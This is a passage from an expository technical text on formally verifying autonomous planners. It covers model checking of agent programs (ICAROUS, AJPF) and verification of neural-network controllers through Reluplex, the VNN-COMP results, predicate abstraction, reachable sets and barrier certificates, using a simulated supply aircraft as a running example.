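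They proved that their example model never produces a plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery or surfaces within three units of distance of a hostile vessel. The proofs assume that the model has the right obstacles, vessel positions and energy use, and they don't cover the software that turns each planned leg into rudder and motor commands. In a simulated mission, a strong current made the first survey use 23,284 units of energy, 62% more than the expected 14,400. The system raised its estimate, dropped one of the three areas and got the vehicle to its recovery point. Replanning saved this mission because the extra energy use showed up early. If the same current had struck on the last leg of a plan with little energy to spare, the vehicle could have run out of battery despite the proof.

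### ICAROUS and the part outside the model

Engineers usually deal with state explosion by leaving things out of the model. NASA's work on ICAROUS, a software architecture for unmanned aircraft, shows the benefit and the risk of doing this. ICAROUS already included formally verified algorithms for avoiding other aircraft and respecting geofences. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz examined the logic that decides which component is in charge during each flight phase. They translated this logic by hand into the language of Spin, a long-established model checker. Their model had a fixed-length flight plan and no other air traffic.

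Humphrey and Muñoz were looking for the cause of a known fault. The component that should start the flight plan after take-off never started on its own, so the developers had added code to run it manually. Spin showed that the component was waiting for the mission status to become "flight", which no part of the program ever set. After they corrected this, the component sent the same plan repeatedly. They corrected that as well, and Spin then found that the landing component could take over without letting the first one shut down properly. They fixed this too, and the final model met their specifications.

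They then made the same changes in an experimental version of the real code, which passed 43 of its 44 integration tests. The failed test concerned the Traffic Monitor, which they had left out of the model, so the fix was not yet right for the whole system even though the proof was correct for the model. Even in this small model, Spin could confirm that the aircraft reached the last two waypoints in order but could not finish checking a formula that covered all of them, even with much more memory.

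Another NASA project started from the possibility that the model might be inaccurate. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes plans to generate monitors from written requirements and use them to check ICAROUS as it runs.

### Checking an agent's own program

A hand translation like the one for ICAROUS can introduce mistakes. Program model checking avoids this step by exploring the program itself. NASA's Ames Research Center developed one such tool, Java PathFinder, for Java programs. Researchers later extended it to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that keep the reasons for each decision explicit. The three terms are metaphors for parts of the program. A belief is an entry in the agent's database, such as "fuel is 8", a desire is a goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is currently acting on.

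Gwendolen is a programming language for such agents. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition and a list of actions. A report that the next cell is clear might trigger a plan for the supply aircraft. The plan's condition would be that the database contains the goal of delivering and a fuel level of at least x + y + 2, and its action would be to order the outward move.

The model checker for Gwendolen is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which runs the agent inside a modified Java virtual machine. When an event may or may not happen, such as the arrival of a sensor report, AJPF follows one branch and then returns to follow the other. At each step it checks the agent's beliefs, goals and actions against the property. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point out that AJPF checks the code the agent will actually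 run, and that checking it beforehand avoids slowing the agent down in use.

The computer scientists Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster use these tools to check the agent separately from its surroundings. They first check its choices in an unrestricted environment, where any combination of reports may arrive at any time. Ten yes-or-no reports give 1,024 combinations at each step, but the check needs no model of weather or aerodynamics. This is feasible because such an agent usually bases its decisions on simple facts like "fuel is low" and leaves continuous control to an autopilot. They then separately state their assumptions about the sensors and the autopilot, support those assumptions by testing or other mathematics, and combine the two parts by ordinary logic.

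Proofs about the agent alone establish only modest claims. For a satellite, they could not show that it always stays on its path, since a broken fuel line might push it off. They could show that if the agent believes the satellite has left the path, it forms an intention to return. Failed proofs were also useful. One revealed that a new order arriving at the wrong moment could leave the satellite trying to reach two positions at once.

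### Twenty-three properties of an unmanned aircraft

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* gives the fullest example of the method. Webster, Cameron and colleagues used Gwendolen to write the decision-making agent for a simulated civil aircraft, then checked 23 properties with AJPF. The properties came from the UK's Rules of the Air and from "airmanship", the unwritten good practice that experts described in interviews. The agent must, for example, have clearance before taxiing, divert when airspace closes, and check fuel before the taxi, cruise and approach phases.

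The number 23 somewhat overstates the variety. Three of the requirements on avoiding collisions share a single formula. If B(p) means that the agent believes p, the formula is

G (B(intruder) → F B(emergency avoidance)).

One of the three requires an aircraft that meets another head-on to turn right. The formula doesn't mention a turn. Webster and colleagues assume that the sensors are accurate, that the route planner chooses a safe turn to the right, and that the flight controls carry it out. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted a minute too late would still satisfy it.

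Checking the rule against flying within 500 feet of another aircraft required a model with actual distances. Webster and colleagues built one for a single head-on encounter at constant altitude and varied the range of the aircraft's sensor from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. AJPF confirmed that the separation never fell below 500 feet.

They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. At the full sensor range, the smallest separation was 1,129 feet in the model but only 820 in the simulator. The modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned gradually. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the 500-foot rule still held. The improved model still overstated the separation by 109 feet, which is an unsafe error because, under a 900-foot rule, the aircraft would have passed in the model and failed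 in the simulator.

A more detailed model does not always give a stronger proof. If the model has only a yes-or-no alert for "intruder ahead", AJPF checks everything the agent could do in response. In a model with positions and speeds, an intruder may never come close enough to set off the alert, so AJPF never checks the agent's response to it. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models at different levels of detail.

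AJPF also found a fault that the simulated flights had missed because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. One property required the agent to eventually delete each fuel reading, so that it would not keep an old one alongside the new. The program received readings at three points but deleted them at only two. On the supply aircraft, such a fault could leave readings of 8 and 4 in the database at (3,1), and the planner might use the 8 to approve an outward move that requires 6. AJPF found the fault in under six minutes. Checking the corrected program took almost two hours for just 365 states, because each state involves running a great deal of Java code.

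### When "the agent believes it is clear" is not enough

Suppose AJPF proves that the supply aircraft enters a cell only if its agent believes the cell is clear:

G (enter → B(clear)).

The staff wants to know that the aircraft enters only clear cells, or G (enter → clear). To derive this from G (enter → B(clear)), which means that the aircraft enters only cells the agent believes are clear, they also need G (B(clear) → clear), which means that the belief is never false. Nobody can prove this from the agent's program, because the accuracy of the belief depends on sensors, maps, radio links and the enemy.

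*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a safety agent to a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores and navigates with unverified software. The agent has one plan, which is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 cm. Benjumea and colleagues used the model checker AJPF to prove that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. For the component that passes speed commands to the wheels, they rewrote the core logic in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and proved that a stop request always replaces the navigation software's command with zero speed.

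These proofs do not establish that the wheels stop. The agent's plan sends the stop command and then adds "stopped" to its own database, so the agent would believe it had stopped even if the brakes had failed. The written requirement was to stop "immediately", but AJPF cannot express time limits, so the formula requires only "eventually". The proofs also assume that the laser scanner detects the obstacle and that messages arrive on time. The evidence that the robot actually stops comes from laboratory tests, in which the researchers moved obstacles into its way and it stopped every time.

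Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend proofs about an agent's beliefs by comparing agents with human pilots. Regulators assume that a pilot with the right information will try to fly safely, and they rarely examine that assumption further. A verifier can examine all of an agent's choices and prove that the agent never picks an option it believes to be unsafe. This would help an inquiry distinguish a bad decision from bad information. But the proof doesn't rule out bad information, which can be just as dangerous to people under the flight path.

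A proof of this kind can also succeed even though the agent is unsafe. An agent that never checks its sensors never believes there is an intruder, so it satisfies the formula for avoiding intruders. Seven of Webster and colleagues' properties guard against this by requiring the agent to keep requesting updates from each of its subsystems, but they don't ensure that those updates are accurate.

If testing shows that the chance of a false "clear" is at most 0.1% on any move, a ten-move sortie has at most a 1% chance of entering a closed cell. This statistical bound does not cover an enemy who forges or blocks reports. The programmer could require a fresh "clear" report before every move and treat silence as "closed". This rule protects the aircraft against lost messages but not forged ones. It also breaks the induction proof, which relied on the aircraft always having a permitted way home.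 If its receiver were jammed at (3,1), the aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, would have no permitted move.

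## How is one decision of a neural network verified?

For a learned planner, a verifier can check the network's output over a whole range of inputs at once. The specification gives a region X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, and the verifier must show that the network's output N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Most tools search X for a counterexample, which is an input whose output falls outside Y, and prove the property by showing that none exists.

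The supply aircraft on its grid doesn't need such tools. Its network can receive only 264 combinations of input values, so a tester can run it on all of them. But a real aircraft measures its position in metres and its fuel in fractions of a litre. If each of the three inputs could take 10,000 values, there would be a trillion combinations.

### Bounds and branches

Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once we know which ReLUs have positive inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then quickly check whether the safety property holds. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and non-positive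 inputs, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

A network with two ReLUs shows how verifiers avoid most of the cases. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1.5. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, layer by layer. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. The property is true, but these limits don't prove it. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs can't both output 1, since one difference is always the negative of the other.

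Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ recovers that fact. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves y ≤ 1.5.

Branch-and-bound repeats this step automatically. The tool computes bounds for a region and stops work on that region if the bounds satisfy the specification. Otherwise it splits the region, or fixes one ReLU as positive or negative, and computes tighter bounds for each part. Most tools also test concrete inputs for violations. If the limit were 0.9, the input (1, 0) would immediately disprove the specification, because it gives y = 1.

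Better bounds mean fewer splits. Many tools enclose each ReLU between straight lines instead of fixed limits. The result is an over-approximation, a simplified model that includes every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Applying this line to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without any split, because the inputs cancel. The lines are still loose in places. When x₁ = x₂ the true output is 0, while the bound remains 1. In a deep network these gaps accumulate from layer to layer, and the tool has to split after all.

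A satisfiability solver searches for a counterexample by writing the network and the violation, here y > 1.5, as one set of constraints and looking for values that satisfy them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method of linear programming to do this for ReLUs. Its solver, also called Reluplex, gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the two values to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if five repairs have not fixed it. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver answered three.

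### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Finding a counterexample is in NP because checking one only requires running the network. The problem is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Katz and colleagues argued this by turning a famous NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

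c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)).

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the results of all n clauses can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the network can output n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The proof must also exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The original proof used an expression meant to admit only values near 0 or 1, but it also admits 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 works because, on the interval from 0 to 1, it holds only at the two ends. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A small or shallow network can therefore still be hard to verify. But this is a worst-case result, and practical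 networks are often much easier.

### ACAS Xu

The field became known through work on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory of certified avionics. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

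Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. That could not rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested points, so Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex. These are seven of them:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
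| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| With the intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
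| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the remaining three, each on a single network, in between 5.5 and 50 hours.

The 35 networks violated the property because they tended strongly to repeat their previous advice. Reviewers later judged this behavior acceptable, so the property had been too strict. The counterexample in the last row revealed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

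These times are out of date. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition still uses the ten properties, in 186 combinations of property and network. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The property about strong turns, on which Reluplex had timed out, is false, and the winning tool found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

### What verifiers can now solve

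The competition has grown quickly. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 and was built in two months by developers using Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

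| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | Fully connected | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | Convolutional, with shortcuts between layers | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Recognising photographs (VGG16) | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
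| Recognising traffic signs | Convolutional, with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Recognising small images (CIFAR-10) | Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

(A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image. A transformer also weighs parts of its input against one another.)

Size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem for a network of 138 million parameters but only 62% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Straight lines enclose some transformer operations less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The size of the input region also matters, because in a tiny region the inputs to most ReLUs stay positive or stay negative, so the verifier doesn't need to split those ReLUs into cases. For the traffic signs, all 36 solved problems were refutations, and no tool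 proved any property.

The percentages don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new network, because the VGG16 set had only 18 problems and the transformer set excluded the images that were easy to prove or easy to attack.

### How often verifiers err

Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong answer for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck or for PyRAT, which came third. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong answers and 2,637 correct ones. Agate, an early-stage tool, gave 955 wrong answers, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. False proofs are much more dangerous than invalid counterexamples because they may put a faulty network on an aircraft, rather than just waste an engineer's time.

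The competition probably misses some false proofs. The judges can overturn a tool's reported proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. In the transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other problems, but its 200 proofs received full marks because the designers had filtered out nearly all the images with known counterexamples. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and reports a property as proved if its estimated output range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are not sound, but many scored as correct.

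Two benchmarks address this problem. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The winner made its only error on the second benchmark.

A more lasting remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. In the example above, if x₁ ≥ x₂ and y were at least 1.5, then x₁ − x₂ would be at least 1.5. But x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0 give x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. A checker only has to combine these inequalities to confirm the contradiction, so users don't have to trust the search that found it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the proofs of Marabou, another verifier. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every entrant.

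Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers use exact real numbers, while the aircraft's computer rounds at each step, so an output just inside a limit in the proof may fall just outside it in flight. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that its answers were therefore not fully guaranteed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of network code with known verdicts for testing tools that check the program as it will run.

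### Why small input changes say little about a mission

Many competition problems concern local robustness, the property that changing an input by less than a set amount δ does not alter the network's decision. This property protects against an attacker who adds faint noise to an image. Proof time can rise quickly as δ grows. At one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

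The regions that local proofs cover are often tiny compared with the changes a network encounters on a mission. One indoor robotics benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone's camera moves much further than that between two frames. An enemy can also use smoke or a decoy, which changes the image far more than faint noise does. Local proofs help with vulnerability to adversarial inputs but not with poor performance in unfamiliar settings, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2025) lists as a separate weakness of learned policies.

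Robustness also doesn't make a decision right. Suppose the supply aircraft is at (3,1) with 4 units of fuel, all of which it needs to get home, and its network orders it to move further out. A proof that the network gives the same order for any fuel level between 3.9 and 4.1 shows only that it makes the same mistake throughout that range. Training a network to be robust can also make it less accurate. In the competition's set of image classifiers trained to be robust, one network correctly classified 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and α,β-CROWN could certify a correct and stable answer for only 35%.

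A property that covers every state is much more useful to a planner than robustness around a few test inputs. The competition includes 12 such problems, which concern safety conditions for simple control tasks, and the winner solved them all. But those networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables.

A proof about single decisions also does not cover their combined effect. A network that outputs "east" at base and "west" at (1,0) satisfies both safety rules, but the aircraft flies back and forth between the two cells until it runs out of fuel. Each decision determines the next input, so a proof about the mission also needs a model of how the aircraft moves. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a separate competition for such closed-loop problems.

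## How is a learned planner verified over a whole mission?

A proof covering a whole mission treats the network and the motion model as a closed loop, in which each action produces the state for the next decision. It must show that no sequence of decisions from any permitted starting state violates the specification.

### How safe decisions lead to unsafe missions

A state can satisfy every rule and still leave the planner no safe action. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is already going too fast to brake in time to avoid a collision. Changing the last decision before the crash doesn't help, because the mistake came several steps earlier.

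The losing set is the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable. If the violation is running out of fuel away from base, the supply aircraft's losing set is the 96 states with f < x + y. Given this set, a verifier would only have to show that no single decision takes the aircraft into it. For most tasks nobody knows the losing set, and for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can compute it exactly in every case.

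Small errors also add up over a mission. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust to small input changes at every step and still break a safety rule over a long run. A one-degree course error hardly matters over 1 km, but after 100 km it puts an aircraft about 1.7 km off its track.

The most direct remedy is bounded model checking, which writes the whole mission as one set of constraints, with a copy of the network for each step, and uses a solver to search for a violation. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann tried this on small planning puzzles in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022). On puzzles with too many states to list, it never checked more than seven steps within 12 hours, while the supply aircraft's sortie can last ten steps.

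### Policy predicate abstraction

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann proposed a method that needs only one copy of the network at a time. It groups states that give the same answers to a chosen list of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the state, such as y ≥ 1. Each group is called an abstract state. The method adds a transition from group A to group B under action a exactly when the policy picks a in some state in A and a leads from that state to B. If no chain of transitions connects a start group to an unsafe group, the policy is safe.

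Every real step of the mission goes from one state to another, so it appears as a transition between the groups containing those states. Any real route to a violation therefore appears as a chain of transitions. But a chain does not always correspond to a real route, because it may enter a group at one state and leave it from another, which no real flight can do. The grouping is an over-approximation, so it can raise false alarms but cannot miss a violation.

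Suppose a network has learned to deliver to (3,1). The aircraft flies east along row 0 to (3,0), north to (3,1), and back the same way. In row 0 the network outputs a move north only at (3,0), and in the open cells of columns 3 and 4 above row 0 it always outputs a move south. The aircraft never visits columns 0 to 2 above row 0, so training left the network's outputs there largely arbitrary. At (2,1) it would output a move north, into the closed cell.

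The predicates "y ≥ 1" and "in the closed cell" divide the cells into three groups: row 0, the open cells above it, and the closed cell. The move north from (3,0) creates a transition from row 0 to the upper cells, and the move north from (2,1) creates one from the upper cells to the closed cell. The tool therefore reports that the aircraft may enter the closed cell, (2,2).

The alarm can be false in two ways. One chain in the abstraction is "north, north", but from base those moves lead to (0,2), not to the closed cell. Another is "east, east, north, north". These moves would take the aircraft from base into (2,2), but the network would not order them, because at (2,0) it orders east.

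To remove the alarm, the tool has to separate (2,0), where the network orders east, from (3,0), where it orders north. Adding the predicate x < 3 does this and splits the map into five groups:

| Group | Where the network can take the aircraft next |
|---|---|
| Row 0, columns 0 to 2 | Along row 0 only |
| Row 0, columns 3 and 4 | Along row 0, or north into the upper cells of columns 3 and 4 |
| Upper cells, columns 3 and 4 | South, within the same columns |
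| Upper open cells, columns 0 to 2 | Possibly into the closed cell |
| Closed cell | Violation |

The aircraft starts in the first group, and no chain from there leads to either of the last two groups. This proves that the aircraft never enters (2,2), even though the network would make a fatal choice at (2,1).

In 2022, people still had to supply the predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated their selection. The tool starts with no predicates, looks for a chain to an unsafe group and tries to replay it. If the moves don't connect, the tool works backwards from the failed step to find a condition that rules the chain out. If the moves connect but the policy would choose a different move in some state, the tool compares that state with one where the policy does choose the chain's move, and adds predicates that tell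 the two apart. In the example, it would compare (2,0) at 8 units of fuel with (3,0) at 7 and add the predicates x < 3 and f > 7. Because the state space is finite and each round separates at least two states, the process must end with a proof or a real violation, given enough time.

### Running times and failures

The automated tool had 12 hours for each of 27 combinations of puzzle and network. Each network had two hidden layers of equal size. The tool proved 14 policies safe, found violations in six and reached no result for the other seven.

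| Puzzle | 16 units per layer | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | Safe, 9 s | Safe, 13 s | Safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks | Safe, 4 min | Safe, 5 min | Safe, 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks | Safe, 8.1 h | No answer | No answer |
| 4 blocks, with costs | Safe, 6 min | Safe, 10 min | Safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, with costs | Safe, 40 min | Safe, 22 min | No answer |
| 8 blocks, with costs | Unsafe, 3 min | No answer | No answer |
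| Sliding tiles | Unsafe, 5 min | Safe, 11.1 h | Safe, 11.7 h |
| Sliding tiles, with costs | Unsafe, 2.2 h | No answer | No answer |
| Truck and bridge | Unsafe, 1 s | Unsafe, 64 s | Unsafe, 1 s |

In the block puzzles, the policy must restack blocks without putting too many on the table, and a move may fail. In the versions "with costs", the network also takes into account the cost of each move. For four blocks and 64 units per layer, including costs raised verification time about 300-fold. In the truck puzzle, the policy must not drive an overloaded truck across a bridge. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv sometimes found violations faster but proved none of the policies safe.

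In the 2022 experiments, checking one fixed policy was sometimes quicker than checking every possible plan, because a trained policy visits far fewer states. The choice of predicates affects the difficulty more than the presence of a network does. Too few predicates leave large groups of states, which make each question about the network slow to answer, and too many produce an enormous number of groups. The automated tool usually reached its limit at around 80 predicates. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to pick only predicates that affect the network's decision. This sometimes helped, but no version was consistently best. The method also requires a formal model of the task and access to the network's weights, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes,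 and a vendor may refuse to provide the weights.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, reports that the sliding-tile policies never reach their goal. The two 11-hour proofs in the table therefore show that these policies are safe, but not that a policy can complete the task safely.

Jain and colleagues replaced the network with a tree ensemble. A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is f < 6?" and outputs a score. The ensemble adds up the scores of 5 to 30 trees for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Predicate abstraction works for any kind of policy as long as there is a solver for the transition question, and one already existed for trees. They trained the trees to imitate neural networks and tested them on the block and truck puzzles, a wheeled robot, and an Airbus logistics task in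 which the policy must never fill every storage rack.

The trees usually performed about as well as the networks they imitated, although good policies for the Airbus task were sometimes hard to learn. Verification was typically orders of magnitude faster. For some trees it took seconds, while the tool had produced no result for the original network after 12 hours. But a proof about the trees doesn't carry over to the network, so a force that wants to rely on the proof has to field the trees. For example, one of the robot's networks could drive it into a wall, while the trees trained to copy that network happened to turn away at the last step.

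### Reachable sets

Predicate abstraction suits planners that choose from a list of actions. For vehicles that move continuously, most tools compute reachable sets instead. From a set of possible states, the tool calculates a set that contains every possible next state plus a small margin, then repeats the calculation on the new set. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, this produces a tube around all possible runs. If the tube never touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the tool has computed.

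The excess grows with each step. Suppose an aircraft is between 1 and 2 km to the right of its track, and its network removes half the error at each step. An error e becomes e − e/2, so after three steps the true error is between 0.125 and 0.25 km. A crude tool bounds the error and the correction separately. It subtracts a correction of 0.5 to 1 km from an error of 1 to 2 km and gets a new error of 0 to 1.5 km. After two more steps, its range is −1.5 to 1.875 km. If airspace 1 km to the left of the track were closed, the tool would raise a false alarm, although the aircraft never crosses the track. A better tool accounts for the correction's dependence on the error and computes e/2 directly.

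Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, keep track of such dependencies across time steps and split the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. They compared their tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 standard problems. Four of the specifications turned out to be false. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, and no other tool solved a problem that CLIPPER didn't. Their results show how far such proofs now reach:

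| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | CLIPPER's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 50 steps, 5 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | 30 steps, 3 s | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Parking a simple car | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 steps, 10 s | Proved in 79 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 steps, 6 s | Proved in 14 min |
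| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 steps, 5 s | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 steps, 40 s | Not proved |

No tool proved the last two. Manganaris and colleagues class reachability analysis as scalable, but here that means handling about half a dozen state variables over a few seconds of motion. A planner that coordinates several aircraft over an hour is far outside this range.

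The proofs also use a model that advances in discrete time steps, and the specification applies only at the end of each step. An aircraft could therefore cross the corner of a closed area between two steps and still satisfy the specification. Kresse and colleagues avoid this by also computing every state the vehicle may pass through between decisions.

They can sometimes remove the time limit as well. If the reachable set after one more step lies inside the set before it, later steps cannot add new states. The set is then an inductive invariant, and the proof holds for all time. Kresse and colleagues obtained such proofs for five controllers that keep a car from hitting the one ahead, though the model has only two state variables, distance and relative speed. These controllers are also easier to verify because each divides the state space into small boxes and takes a single action throughout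 each box.

All five controllers needed repairs first. When the tool finds a possible violation, it searches backwards for the last point where a different action would have avoided it, then changes the action only in that box. Without prior knowledge of the losing set, the tool took about 19 seconds per controller for verification and repair combined.

Another of Kresse and colleagues' controllers, for a small vehicle, completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the tool could not prove it safe until 39 boxes were changed, which took 42 seconds. Simulated runs almost never visited several of those boxes. They may have contained rare real failures, or the tool's bounds may have been too loose there. The researchers can't tell which, but it hardly matters for a safety case, because the tool proved the repaired controller safe.

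Tools can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them. This is harder because the tool has to trace sets backwards through the network. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward sets and reports that this improves performance.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety for all time without computing any reachable set. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

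- **Start:** B(s) ≤ 0 for every start state s.
- **Separation:** B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- **Step:** If B(s) ≤ 0 and the policy can take the system from s to s′, then B(s′) ≤ 0.

B starts at or below zero in every run, and the step condition keeps it there. B is above zero in every unsafe state, so no run can reach one. In the terms used for hand-programmed planners, "B ≤ 0" is an inductive invariant.

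One candidate for the supply aircraft's fuel is B = x + y − f, which restates the invariant already proved for the hand-programmed planner. It fails for the learned policy described above. At (2,1) with 3 units of fuel, B is 0, and the network's order to fly north would raise it to 2. The aircraft never visits (2,1), but the step condition must hold at every state where B ≤ 0. The designer therefore needs a different B for this policy, one that is also positive in the part of the map where the network's choices are bad.

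Finding such a function by hand is hard with many variables, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. Training adjusts its weights until the three conditions hold at a large sample of states. Because this does not prove that they hold at other states, a verifier then searches for a state that breaks a condition, using the methods for single networks. The start and separation conditions involve only B, but the step condition involves the policy, the motion model and B in sequence. If the search finds a counterexample, the developer adds it to the training data and repeats the process. Failure to find a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it.

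*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids the separate check by training on whole sets of states instead of samples, so the certificate is guaranteed to be valid once training converges. The networks used for B were small, with at most ten neurons per layer, and the shallowest could not handle the more complex systems.

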